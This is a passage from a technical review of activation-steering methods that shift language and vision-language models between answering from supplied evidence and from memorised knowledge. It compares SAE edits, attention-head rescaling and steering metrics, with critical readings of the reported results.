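A single direction may mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths, most of which are zero and none of which is negative. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation:

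ĥ = Σ_i z_i f_i + b

Each f_i is a fixed direction for feature i, and b is a constant. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, so an edit can change one property without affecting the others.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, use SAEs to control whether a language model follows its prompt or its memory. Their method, SpARE, differs from PvP and the learned subspace in how it labels runs. It sorts them by the source the model actually followed, not by what a prompt asked for:

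1. Give the model questions with false passages and sort the runs into those that produced the evidence answer (group C) and those that produced the prior answer (group M).
2. Encode the last-token activation of each run with the SAE and average the feature strengths within each group.
3. Calculate each feature's mutual information with the group label, which measures how much the feature's strength reveals about the source the model followed. Keep the features with the highest values.
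4. Call a kept feature a context feature if it is stronger on average in group C, and a memory feature otherwise.

The selection is narrow. In Gemma-2 9B, Zhao and colleagues edit fewer than 0.05% of the SAE features across six layers.

To steer towards memory, SpARE weakens the context features and strengthens the memory features, with a cap on each change. Let z_C,i be the average strength of context feature i in group C, and z_M,i the average strength of memory feature i in group M. The amounts to remove and add are

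z⁻_i = min(z_i, z_C,i) and z⁺_i = max(z_M,i − z_i, 0)

Suppose a context feature has strength 2 in the current run and averages 5 in group C. SpARE removes 2, because removing 5 would leave a negative strength. A memory feature at 1 that averages 4 in group M gains 3, and one already at 6 gains nothing. The method then decodes both lists and changes the activation by α times the difference:

h' = h + α(decode(z⁺) − decode(z⁻))

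Steering towards the text swaps the roles of the two sets of features. The caps matter a great deal, since steering had little effect when Zhao and colleagues applied the same fixed edit to every input.

The table gives results on NQSwap, the dataset of Wikipedia passages with swapped names. Each figure is the percentage of all test questions on which the model gave exactly the target answer. "Added vector" is the activation-addition method of Turner and colleagues, and "prompt examples" are worked examples that follow the desired source.

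| Model | Target source | No steering | Added vector | Prompt examples | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | memory | 27 | 38 | 44 | 48 |
| | text | 43 | 52 | 73 | 78 |
| Llama-2 7B | memory | 22 | 31 | 32 | 44 |
| | text | 42 | 47 | 63 | 69 |
| Gemma-2 9B | memory | 26 | 28 | 43 | 44 |
| | text | 46 | 47 | 70 | 74 |

SpARE beats the added vector by a wide margin in most rows, but its lead over prompt examples is sometimes only one or a few points. TaskVec, a simpler vector method that doesn't use an SAE, can also come close to SpARE. On Macnoise, another set of questions with false passages, SpARE brought Llama-3 8B to 92% when steering towards the text, while TaskVec reached 88%. For Llama-2 7B, both reached 87%.

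Sorting by behaviour avoids the wording confound, since no instruction separates the groups, but it puts different questions in each group. A model is more likely to resist a false passage about a fact it knows well, so group M may contain more famous people and places. Features that distinguish the groups could then represent fame, confidence or the type of answer instead of source choice. Comparing runs on the same question, or at least on questions of the same type, would reduce this risk.

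When Zhao and colleagues removed the features of the unwanted source without adding those of the other, the model gave neither the prior nor the evidence answer on any test question. They take this as a sign that SpARE successfully removes the original behaviour. But if the features only selected a source, removing the context features would probably leave at least some prior answers. The result therefore suggests that the edit also removes something the model needs to answer at all. Adding features without removing any did worse than no steering.

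SpARE itself needs no training, but it requires an SAE for the model and layer being steered. Public SAEs existed for Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, and Zhao and colleagues trained their own for Llama-2 7B. For a model without public SAEs, training them is the most resource-intensive step.

### Keeping what the autoencoder leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation h perfectly, so h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error. Changing the SAE's latent code from z to z' and replacing h with decode(z') discards e, along with any information it contains. Zhao and colleagues got almost no correct answers with this method.

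Nooralahzadeh and colleagues solve the problem by adding only the decoded difference:

h' = h + decode(z') − decode(z)

Since decode(z) = ĥ, this equals decode(z') + e, so the edit preserves the error term e and the constant b cancels. If the edit changes no features, h' equals h exactly. SpARE's formula also adds decoded changes to the original activation.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues train a small SAE, with four times as many features as the activation has entries, at the layer they want to edit. They score each feature by how much its average value differs between altered and ordinary pictures, multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. This favours features that both respond to the alteration and have a large effect on the activation. They strengthen the top 50 "visual" features and weaken the top 50 "prior" ones. These labels come from the same comparison as their simple vector,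 so the edit has the same confound. A feature counts as "visual" if it is stronger for altered pictures, whether or not the model follows the picture.

The table compares the two edits on the same 293 colour cases, at the best layer for each.

| Model | Simple vector: corrected / spoiled | Net gain | SAE edit: corrected / spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 6 / 2 | +1.4 points | 6 / 0 | +2.0 points |
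| InternVL2 8B | 16 / 6 | +3.4 points | 14 / 3 | +3.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 11 / 1 | +3.4 points | 8 / 2 | +2.0 points |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the SAE edit is more precise because it spoils fewer right answers. That holds for two of the three models, but the differences are only one to three answers. They report that either method takes about 200 forward passes, plus training for the SAE. On this evidence, the extra training brings little benefit.

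### Rescaling attention heads

Another way to steer, which needs no vector, is to change how much certain attention heads draw on the image. Ortu and colleagues do this in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B, using pictures of implausible scenes such as a wolf howling at the sun. They apply the logit lens to each head's output at the last token and count how often it favours the prior answer ("moon") over the evidence answer ("sun"). They select the 20 heads that most favour each answer, out of 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma3.

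In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favour the evidence answer place about 60% of their attention on image tokens. The figure is just under 30% for heads that favour the prior answer and 22% for the average head. The intervention follows from this difference. To steer towards memory with strength λ, it multiplies two sets of attention weights at the last token:

- in the evidence heads, weights on image tokens by (1 − λ)
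- in the prior heads, weights on text tokens by (1 + λ)

A negative λ steers towards the image. With λ = 0.5, an evidence head's attention to the image drops from 60% to 30%. The other 40% stays the same because steering changes the weights after they have been normalised to sum to 1. The head therefore attends less to the image and also contributes less overall.

With the picture present, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the prior answer in 27% of cases. The intervention raised this to 74% in one direction and lowered it to 16% in the other. It raised Gemma3's rate to 83%, from a baseline that Ortu and colleagues report as 24% in one place and 18% in another. The same intervention on 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

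Ortu and colleagues tested whether weakening the evidence heads impairs the model's vision in general. They used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Suppressing the heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged in both models, whereas removing the image reduced it to chance. The heads are therefore not necessary for recognising ordinary objects, but they might still matter for harder visual tasks, such as counting or reading small text.

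Ranking heads by the words they promote introduces a confound, because the prior answers are by design the more conventional endings. A head that favours common phrases would look like a memory head even if it retrieved no facts. The logit lens also measures only a head's direct contribution to the output, so it would miss an earlier head that determines which source later heads use. Ortu and colleagues got similar results on a second, more photorealistic dataset. They selected heads again for that dataset, so the results show that the procedure carries over but don't show whether the same heads would work on both.

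The method needs little data, just over 430 examples per model, and no training. It does require software that exposes individual attention weights.

### Ranking layers with trained readouts

The head-selection step can also use a more powerful classifier. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate classifier for each head or layer and ranks these components by how well their classifiers distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour. The scores show where to steer, and the steering vectors come from another method.

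Each readout is an autoencoder that compresses an activation into a short sequence of codes, by default eight codes from a shared set of 32. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and pulls together activations with the same behaviour label. Two small networks then learn which code sequences are typical of each behaviour. A new activation's score is the log ratio of the probabilities that these two networks assign to its codes. The method ranks components by the AUC of these scores on validation data. When steering heads, it also scales each head's steering strength by its AUC.

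The method is more complex than a simple linear classifier because such a classifier can miss behaviour that an activation encodes non-linearly. For source choice, Zhan and colleagues applied the method to the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B, selected the layers with an AUC above 0.88, and steered them with vectors from SpARE. This added layers 5, 11 and 12 to the layers 13 to 16 that SpARE had used.

On NQSwap, accuracy rose from 47.5 to 49.3% when steering towards memory and from 77.7 to 80.2% when steering towards the text. Each figure has a reported spread of about 1.2 to 1.6 points, so these small gains could partly be noise. On Macnoise, the gains were 1.9 and 0.6 points.

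NQSwap supplied 3,038 training examples. Training one layer takes about three minutes and 1.6 gigabytes of GPU memory, so training all 32 in sequence takes roughly an hour and a half. One head takes about 50 seconds, so ranking all 1,024 heads of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time would take around 14 hours, although the heads can run in parallel.

A more powerful readout is also more easily confounded. It can separate the two groups by any property that differs between them, including the type of question or the expected answer, and a high AUC does not indicate which property it used. A high AUC also does not show that the layer influences the choice, since a layer can contain information about a decision made earlier. The steering results are a better test, and here they suggest that the extra layers help only slightly.

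## Choosing the layer, token position and strength

A steering vector needs three settings: the layer at which to add it, the token positions to add it to, and the strength α. They depend on one another, so the best strength at one layer may be too weak or too strong at the next. Researchers therefore usually search over combinations:

1. Compute the vector from one set of conflict cases.
2. On a second set, the validation set, try different layers, positions and strengths. Measure how often the answer changes as intended and whether the text stays fluent.
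3. Run the best combination once on a third set.

The third set is necessary because the best setting in a large search scores well partly by luck. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried five layers and six nonzero strengths per model for their simple vector, or 30 combinations. Suppose each combination changed 8 of the 293 test answers, and each change was equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one. The average gain would be zero, but the best of 30 independent combinations would typically show a net gain of about 6 answers, or 2 percentage points. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring settings tend to behave alike, but it could still matter when the reported gains are at most 3.4 points.

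### Layer

PvP works best in a run of consecutive layers around the middle of the network or somewhat later. The table shows the layer windows that Golovanevsky and colleagues found most effective. The last column gives the average crossover layer reported by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, where the pictured colour overtakes the memorised one under the logit lens.

| Model | Colour, towards image | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards image | Size, towards memory | Colour crossover |
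|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next (32 layers) | 16–19 | 11–18 | 10–18 | 14–23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (28 layers) | 18–21 | 17–22 | 17–24 | 11–22 | 19.8 |
| Janus-Pro (30 layers) | 17–20 | 16–19 | 15–18 | 17–21 | 10.8 |

Because PvP has no strength multiplier, the only way to strengthen its steering is to add vectors in more layers. Steering colour answers towards the image took four layers in every model, while steering them towards memory took eight in LLaVA-Next and six in Qwen2-VL. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that it is easier to override memory than to restore it. The layer counts support this less clearly in Janus-Pro, which needed four in both directions. The researchers do not explain how they chose these ranges of layers, or how much worse a slightly narrower or wider range would work.

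Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue instead that the crossover marks where a decision becomes visible, and that steering has to happen earlier, while the activations can still change. In InternVL2, their simple vector gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 points at layers 6 and 13, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 points at layer 26. They treat layer 26 as the crossover, although they put this model's average crossover at 21.2 elsewhere in the paper.

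The first half of this argument is sound. The logit lens reads only the last token position, so an answer that appears there at layer 21 may depend on what earlier layers did at the image positions. The second half is too general, for three reasons:

- In LLaVA-v1.5, the best layer for the simple vector was 12, close to that model's average crossover of 13.5.
- In InternVL2, replacing the activations at every position at layer 19 flipped 63% of answers from the pictured colour to the memorised one. Layer 19 was therefore not too late to change the answer, even though adding the vector there achieved nothing.
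- None of the PvP windows ends before the crossover, and two of the three windows for steering colour towards the image begin after it.

More likely, the best layer depends on what the vector represents. A vector computed from two pictures mostly strengthens a visual signal, which later layers still have to process and pass on. A vector computed from two questions can act directly on the position that produces the answer, which works best once the relevant information has reached that position.

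Activation patching can narrow the search. Li and colleagues patched the attention outputs at the last token position in their fine-tuned models to find the band of layers where this flipped the decision. The band lay in the middle-to-upper part of the network in all six models. It was widest in Qwen3.5-4B, where it covered 12 layers, from 10 to 21. They then learned their direction at the end of the band and tuned the strength for each model on validation examples.

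In Lietzow and colleagues' experiments, patching also became effective at roughly the layers that PvP uses. The earliest layer at which patching the last token from the question about the picture into the general question flipped at least half of the answers was layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The PvP windows for steering colour towards the image begin at layer 16 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL, an earlier model with the same number of layers as Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

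### Token position

PvP changes only the last text token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that edit useless and steer every token position, in both the prompt and the generated answer. Both groups tested Qwen2-VL on the same dataset, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. At least four other differences between the studies could contribute.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues average each activation over all token positions before subtracting one condition from the other. LLaVA-v1.5 splits an image into 24 by 24 patches, or 576 image tokens, while a short question adds perhaps a few dozen text tokens. The resulting vector therefore reflects almost entirely how the image tokens change, and there is little reason to expect later layers to respond to it when it is added at the last token. A PvP vector, by contrast, is computed from activations at the last token and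 added back at that position.

PvP varies the question, which the model has to combine with everything else at the last token. Varying the picture instead puts most of the difference in activations at the image positions.

**The number of layers.** PvP adds a vector in 4 to 12 layers, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues add one in a single layer. If the image's answer starts 5 logits behind the competing answer and each layer's push adds 2, steering one layer leaves it 3 behind, and steering four puts it 3 ahead. Real effects do not add up this neatly, but a push too small to change the answer in one layer could still change it when applied in four.

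Vankadaru and DuTell report that image evidence reaches the last token past the middle of the network, so an edit to that token at layer 3 or 6 comes long before the evidence arrives. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do not say at which layers they tried last-token steering.

There is fairly direct evidence that depth matters. In a robustness check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the picture, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do, but still patched only the last token. The patches restored the other picture's answer, and most of the effect built up over a band of 7 to 16 layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through the network. The last-token patches that flipped only 0 to 1% of answers were at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, or 38 to 64% of the way through, so some of them were probably too early in the network.

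The claim that last-token edits fail in vision-language models is too broad. Patching the last token's activation at the final layer must copy the answer, because the logits at that position depend only on that activation. In another example, Li and colleagues more than doubled average pair accuracy across six vision-language models by clamping one direction at the last token.

It is unclear which of the four differences explains the failure Nooralahzadeh and colleagues observed. Computing their picture contrast at the last token of Qwen2-VL and adding it there in layers 18 to 21 could help answer this. So could adding a PvP vector in a single layer, first at the last token and then at every position. Neither paper reports either test.

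### Strength

The value of α means little without the lengths of the steering vector v and the activation it is added to. If v has length 2 and the activation has length 100, a strength of 3 adds a vector 6% as long as the activation, and a strength of 30 adds one 60% as long. At a strength of 100, the added vector is twice as long as the activation and overwhelms most of what the model has computed. Strengths from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers also report these lengths.

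Farahani and colleagues ran the broadest test of strength, using three small language models: Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2 1B and T5Gemma-2B, which has a separate encoder for its input. Their vector is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones. Adding it steers towards memory, and subtracting it steers towards copying from the context. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in both directions, at every layer, and at three positions in the prompt:

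- the false answer in the context, such as "Americas", which they call the object token
- the subject of the question, such as "Elkhorn Ridge"
- the last token

They also tested both orders of question and context in the prompt. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is low for text to which a language model assigns high probability and rises sharply for garbled text.

A strength of 1 was too weak in either direction. Steering toward copying worked best at −3, with little loss of fluency, and was effective at any of the three token positions. Steering toward recall needed a strength of +30, which raised perplexity sharply, and worked only at the object token. At the subject or last token, it made the model copy less often but did not restore the true answer.

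At a strength of 100, steering in either direction made the text incoherent, but the F1 score, which measures word overlap between an output and a target answer, often stayed high. A search that maximised only F1 could therefore select a setting that produces the right word surrounded by nonsense.

The strengths tested were widely spaced and did not include 10 or 50, so the results show only that +30 was the best of four values for restoring recall. Copying worked best at layer 12 in Gemma2, 10 in T5Gemma and 5 in OLMo-2, while recall worked best at layer 6 in Gemma2, layers 2 to 3 in T5Gemma and layers 2 to 5 in OLMo-2. Since vectors and activations can differ in length from layer to layer, the tenfold difference in α does not mean that recall needs an intervention ten times as strong.

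For recall, the peak rates in this paper are the share of questions on which the steered model gave exactly the true answer, at whichever layer worked best. Without steering, the share was close to zero because the context stated a false answer.

| Model | PopQA, question first | PopQA, context first | EntityQuestions, question first | EntityQuestions, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 54% | 53% | 43% |
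| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 70% | 74% | 68% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 25% | 52% | 36% | 54% |

The paper's text gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma2 on EntityQuestions. Farahani and colleagues suggest that steering may work better in larger models, because OLMo-2 did much worse than the two larger models. However, that gap mostly disappears when the context comes first, and OLMo-2 then roughly matches Gemma2.

The copying rates are harder to interpret. A figure caption gives 34%, 46% and 15% as the peak rates with steering on PopQA for Gemma2, T5Gemma and OLMo-2. The text gives 34%, 54% and 15% as the rates at which the same models recalled the true answer before steering. Two different quantities are unlikely to match so closely, so these numbers are not safe to use as success rates for copying. When the context comes first, the captioned peaks are much lower, at 3 to 31%.

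If the captions are right, steering in every model induced copying less often than it restored recall. The paper's title says that copying is easier to induce, but "easier" would then mean that inducing it takes a smaller strength, works at more positions and reduces fluency less.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the prompt, which instructs the model to copy the answer from the context if it is there and to use its own knowledge otherwise. Steering towards copying therefore reinforces this instruction, while steering towards recall works against both the instruction and an explicit false statement. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may shape the behaviour they are measuring.

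They also suggest that steering at the last token is too late to restore recall, because the model already relies on the context by then. This cannot be true of all language models, since Minder and colleagues steered fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B both toward the context and toward recall by clamping a single direction at the last token. The steering may instead have failed because the vector captures whether a sentence is relevant, information that may no longer be needed at the last token.

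### Attention heads that bring in memory

Lietzow and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why memory is harder to restore than evidence is to follow. They looked for the attention heads that decide between "red" and "blue" when a model sees a blue strawberry. The analysis uses only their filtered pictures, on which each model already switches source when asked. The search went as follows:

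1. Patch each head's last-token output between the question about the picture and the general question, in both directions, and measure how far the answer moves towards the source run.
2. Plot all the heads by these two scores and find the main axis along which they vary. Most heads lie near zero.
3. Select the heads more than two standard deviations out along that axis. A promoting head moves the answer towards the source run, and a suppressing head moves it away.

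Between 2.5 and 4.8% of all heads passed this threshold, most of them in the second half of the network. The researchers then set the promoting heads' last-token outputs to zero and counted how often the answer switched to the competing colour.

| Model | Promoting heads removed | Memory answers flipped | Image answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 85% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68% | 2.4% |
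| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 96% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 89% | 1.7% |

The promoting heads make up 1.6 to 3.8% of each model's heads. Removing the suppressing heads flipped 0.5 to 19% of memory answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory instead.

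The effect is more concentrated in some models than in others. In PaliGemma 2 3B, removing one head flipped 59% of memory answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing the most important head flipped only 9%, and most of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were removed together did not change when any single head was removed. A method that edits a single head could therefore work well in PaliGemma 2 3B but fail in Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

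The selected heads are of two kinds. Routing heads influence which information reaches the answer position but do not favour a particular colour. Writing heads come later and add the answer to the residual stream. To tell them apart, the researchers took the difference in each head's output between the two questions and converted it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a few late heads, the pictured colour was among the 20 highest-scoring tokens in more than 80% of cases. This almost never happened for most of the other selected heads, although removing the group had a large effect.

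Routing also differs across model families. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on image tokens when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma 2, the selected heads attended to the image about equally for both questions, so the difference must lie in the information they extracted. Searching for heads that shift their attention would therefore miss the ones selected in PaliGemma 2.

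MLP blocks had weaker and less consistent effects. Removing the promoting blocks flipped 74% of memory answers in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 29% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but the other three models had no such blocks. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks amplify memorised facts after the heads have selected a source.

The main weakness of the search is that it compares two questions, so the heads it finds may detect the word "usually". They would then be necessary for following that request, whether or not they retrieve the fact. When Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the picture instead, they found a different but overlapping set of heads. Removing the promoting heads in this set flipped between 2 and 41% of image answers. The highest figure was for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where the removal flipped only 1% of memory answers. Image answers therefore also depend on particular heads in some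 models, though less heavily than memory answers do. The researchers propose varying both the question and the picture, which would separate the effect of the wording from that of the conflict.

The result extends beyond colour. On implausible scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, the same search found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 2 10B. Removing the promoting heads found on these scenes flipped 38 to 59% of memory answers and 4 to 14% of image answers. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

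If this account is right, steering towards the image only has to disable a few heads, while steering towards memory has to make them produce the correct fact. This would fit the narrower windows that PvP needed to steer colour towards the image in two of its three models. The account has not led to a tested control method, because Lietzow and colleagues removed heads to explain the models' behaviour and did not compare removal with adding a vector.

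### Shifts in attention under steering

The table gives Golovanevsky and colleagues' attention measurements for all three models. Each figure is the largest change at any layer in the share of attention on image tokens, in percentage points. LLaVA-Next's 40 means that the share rose by 40 points at the layer where it changed most, not that it reached 40%.

| Model | Attribute | Vector towards image | Rewording towards image | Vector towards memory | Rewording towards memory |
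|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | colour | +40.0 | +13.1 | −15.6 | −13.1 |
| | size | +10.9 | +3.2 | −7.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | colour | +21.8 | +12.8 | −25.2 | −12.4 |
| | size | +14.1 | +4.7 | −10.8 | −4.7 |
| Janus-Pro | colour | +19.5 | +11.7 | −11.0 | −10.2 |
| | size | +2.4 | +1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The vector usually produces larger shifts, which suggests that it acts partly through routing heads. Farahani and colleagues saw a similar change in text. When they steered Gemma2 towards memory at the object token, later layers attended less to the false answer in the context and more to the subject of the question. The most probable answer switched to the true one. Steering towards copying increased attention to the false answer.

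Steering cannot work only by shifting attention, though. Steering Janus-Pro towards the image on size questions raised its attention to image tokens by at most 2.4 points but flipped 71% of the answers. The same intervention in LLaVA-Next raised attention by up to 10.9 points and flipped 67%. In Janus-Pro, the vector probably changes what the heads extract from the image, as the question does in PaliGemma 2, or acts on the answer more directly. A large shift in attention therefore does not reliably indicate which layer or strength will work best.

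## Measuring whether steering worked

The success rate of a single steering experiment can be 3%, 21% or 33%, depending on what the researchers divide by. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered InternVL2, a model of 8 billion parameters, towards the image by adding their simple vector at layer 3. They tested it on 293 recoloured objects and counted an answer as right if it followed the picture. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

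| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before steering | 239 | 6 | 245 |
| Wrong before steering | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 255 | 38 | 293 |

Four common measures come from this table:

- The flip rate is the share of a stated set of inputs on which steering changes the answer to the intended one. On the 48 wrong answers, it is 16/48, or 33%. It leaves out everything that happens to the other 245.
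- The damage rate is the share of right answers that steering makes wrong, here 6/245, or 2.4%.
- The net change in accuracy is (16 − 6)/293, or 3.4 percentage points. A vector that repaired 40 answers and spoiled 30 would get the same score.
- Gap closure is (steered − unsteered)/(reference − unsteered), where each term is an accuracy and the reference is a level worth aiming for. With perfect accuracy as the reference, it is 10/48, or 21%. A lower reference would make the same steering look better.

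The net change also depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. If w is the share of wrong answers before steering, r the flip rate on those answers and d the damage rate, then

net change = w·r − (1 − w)·d

For InternVL2, w is 16.4%, which gives the 3.4-point gain. If r and d stayed the same on a set where the model was wrong 2% of the time, steering would lower accuracy by 1.7 points. Steering breaks even when the model's error rate before steering is d/(r + d), or about 7%. Most ordinary photographs do not contradict the model's memory, so a gain on a test set of only conflict cases could easily become a loss in normal use.

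A flip rate depends on which changes count as flips and which answers are included in the total. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched InternVL2's activations at every token position, 97 of 100 answers changed in some way. Only 63 changed from the pictured colour to the usual one, but these were 79% of the answers that had followed the picture before patching.

### What the PvP rates count

Golovanevsky and colleagues report flip rates only for inputs that the model got wrong before steering. In the preprint, steering towards the image flipped an average of 92.5% of colour answers (90 to 94% for individual models) and 74.6% of size answers. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 gives 99.3% and 80.8%, with no explanation for the change.

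These rates leave out the right answers that steering makes wrong, which could outnumber the wrong answers it corrects. In the test by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, Qwen2-VL gave 259 right answers and 34 wrong ones. A vector that corrected 94% of the wrong answers would fix 32 of them, but it would still lower accuracy if it made more than 32 of the right answers wrong, or just over 12% of them.

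The choice of denominator explains part of the gap between PvP's rates and the simple vector's gains of 1 to 4 points. Qwen2-VL was already right 88.4% of the time, so even perfect steering could have added only 11.6 points. On the wrong answers alone, the simple vector had a flip rate of 32% in Qwen2-VL, 33% in InternVL2 and 15% in LLaVA-v1.5. Both groups tested Qwen2-VL, where the simple vector gained 3.4 points and PvP's rate was 94%, about three times the simple vector's flip rate. The different contrasts, token positions and numbers of layers probably explain some of the remaining gap, and the two groups may also have counted different kinds of question.

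Golovanevsky and colleagues do not state which questions they counted. There are two plausible readings for steering towards the image:

1. They counted "this" questions that the model answered wrongly. A flip then repairs a mistake.
2. They counted "most" questions that the model answered with the usual colour. That answer is right for the question and "wrong" only in the sense that it differs from the steering target. A flip then turns a right answer into a wrong one.

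The second reading fits their analysis of activations better, because there they steer "most" questions towards the image and "this" questions towards memory. The reported percentages can partly check this, since each must equal a whole number of answers divided by the size of the set. For steering colour answers towards memory, the rates for LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro are 57.2, 56.8 and 46.3%. These match 269 of 470, 273 of 481 and 220 of 475, where each total is the number of "this" questions the model answered correctly. Two of the three rates are impossible if the set was instead all the "most" questions each model got wrong. This is only weak evidence for the second reading, because such matches can arise by chance. For steering towards the image, neither reading fits all three colour rates.

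If the second reading is right, a vector should have to change more answers than rewording the question does. LLaVA-Next answered 218 "most" questions about recoloured objects with the usual colour, but answered only 105 "this" questions about the same pictures incorrectly. Replacing "most" with "this" must therefore have changed at least 113 of the 218 answers (52%) to the pictured colour. The same calculation gives at least 66% for Qwen2-VL and 60% for Janus-Pro. PvP's rates of 90% or more are above these minimums, but the true rates for rewording could be too.

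The apparent lack of held-out objects probably inflates PvP's rates much less than the choice of inputs does.

### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy requires a method to work in both directions on the same conflict case:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i E_i · M_i

N is the number of cases. E_i is 1 if the model gives the evidence answer to case i when set to follow the evidence, and 0 otherwise. M_i is 1 if it gives the prior answer when set to follow memory, and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives the evidence answer has E_i = 1 and M_i = 0 in every case, so its average accuracy over the two settings is 50% but its pair accuracy is 0%.

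Li and colleagues report pair accuracy on the pictures in WhatIfVis and accuracy in each setting. When a measure only compares the probabilities of two answers, every case falls into one of four groups, and subtraction gives the size of each group. The figures are averages over six models.

| Condition | Switches as intended | Evidence answer in both settings | Prior answer in both settings | Switches the wrong way |
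|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, written instructions | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Original model, steering without instructions | 37.7% | 17.0% | 39.9% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, written instructions | 52.7% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |

With written instructions, the original models favoured the same source in both settings in 85% of cases. They almost never did the opposite of what they were told, so the problem was that the instructions had too little effect. Steering reduced the 85% to 57%, but it also raised the share of reversed cases from almost zero to 5.4%. In these cases, the model favoured memory when set to follow the picture and the picture when set to follow memory. Pair accuracy alone would not distinguish them from cases in which steering did nothing.

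Averaging the two settings would have made the improvement look much smaller. Steering raises the average by 9 points, from 57.3% to 66.2%, but raises pair accuracy by 23 points.

### Deciding which answer the model gave

The figures in the table above compare the probabilities of two candidate answers. Li and colleagues also used exact match, which requires the model's generated text to be identical to the expected answer in both settings. They generated the text with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token.

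| Condition | Pair accuracy by probability | Pair accuracy by exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, written instructions | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Original model, steering without instructions | 37.7% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned model, written instructions | 52.7% | 35.9% |

Steering closes 61% of the gap to the fine-tuned model (23.0/38.0) when measured by probability, but only 35% (9.7/27.7) when measured by exact match. The choice of metric changes how close steering appears to come to fine-tuning, but not the order of the three conditions.

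Exact match can be too strict, since it rejects "emerald" when the expected answer is "green". It may also lower the scores of steering more than those of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches a model how to format its answers as well as which source to use. Comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers can be too lenient, because it ignores every other answer. If the logits are 5 for "purple", 2 for "blue" and 1 for "red", comparing "blue" with "red" counts as a success for "blue", although the model would answer "purple". Reporting the share of outputs that match neither candidate, with some examples, would help separate wrong answers from differences in wording.

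Results also depend on the token position at which researchers compare probabilities. In WhatIfVis, the prompt ends with the start of a reply, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by", so the next token should begin the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead compared the logits of the two colours at the last token of the input. By that measure, InternVL2 favoured the pictured colour in only 58% of 493 cases, yet it answered 84% of the 293 test cases correctly. A random split of the pictures is very unlikely to explain the 26-point difference.

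A likely reason is that InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next were about to begin a sentence like "The banana is blue", since the pictured colour ranked between 69th and 559th among their possible next tokens. The colour logits at the first token are a poor guide to how such a sentence will end.

Spelling can have a similar effect, because "blue", "Blue" and "blue" with a space before it may be different tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the highest logit among up to six forms of each colour. For BLIP-2, this moved the pictured colour's average rank from 170 to 2.8.

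Dataset labels can also cause errors. In *Visual Counterfact*, the public release of the blue-strawberry dataset, the field "correct_answer" contains the usual colour and "incorrect_answer" the pictured one, so scoring "this" questions against "correct_answer" would reverse the results. Some objects also have several accepted colours. A Christmas stocking can be red, white or green, and a European fire salamander can be red, orange, yellow or black. A scoring script that checks only the first colour would reject valid answers from memory. A script that accepts any of them would make success at steering towards memory easier for these objects than for a strawberry, which has only one accepted colour.

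### Changes in logit difference

The margin, the logit of the evidence answer minus that of the prior answer, can reveal an effect too small to change the output. The measure of steering is the change in this margin:

change in logit difference = margin with steering − margin without steering

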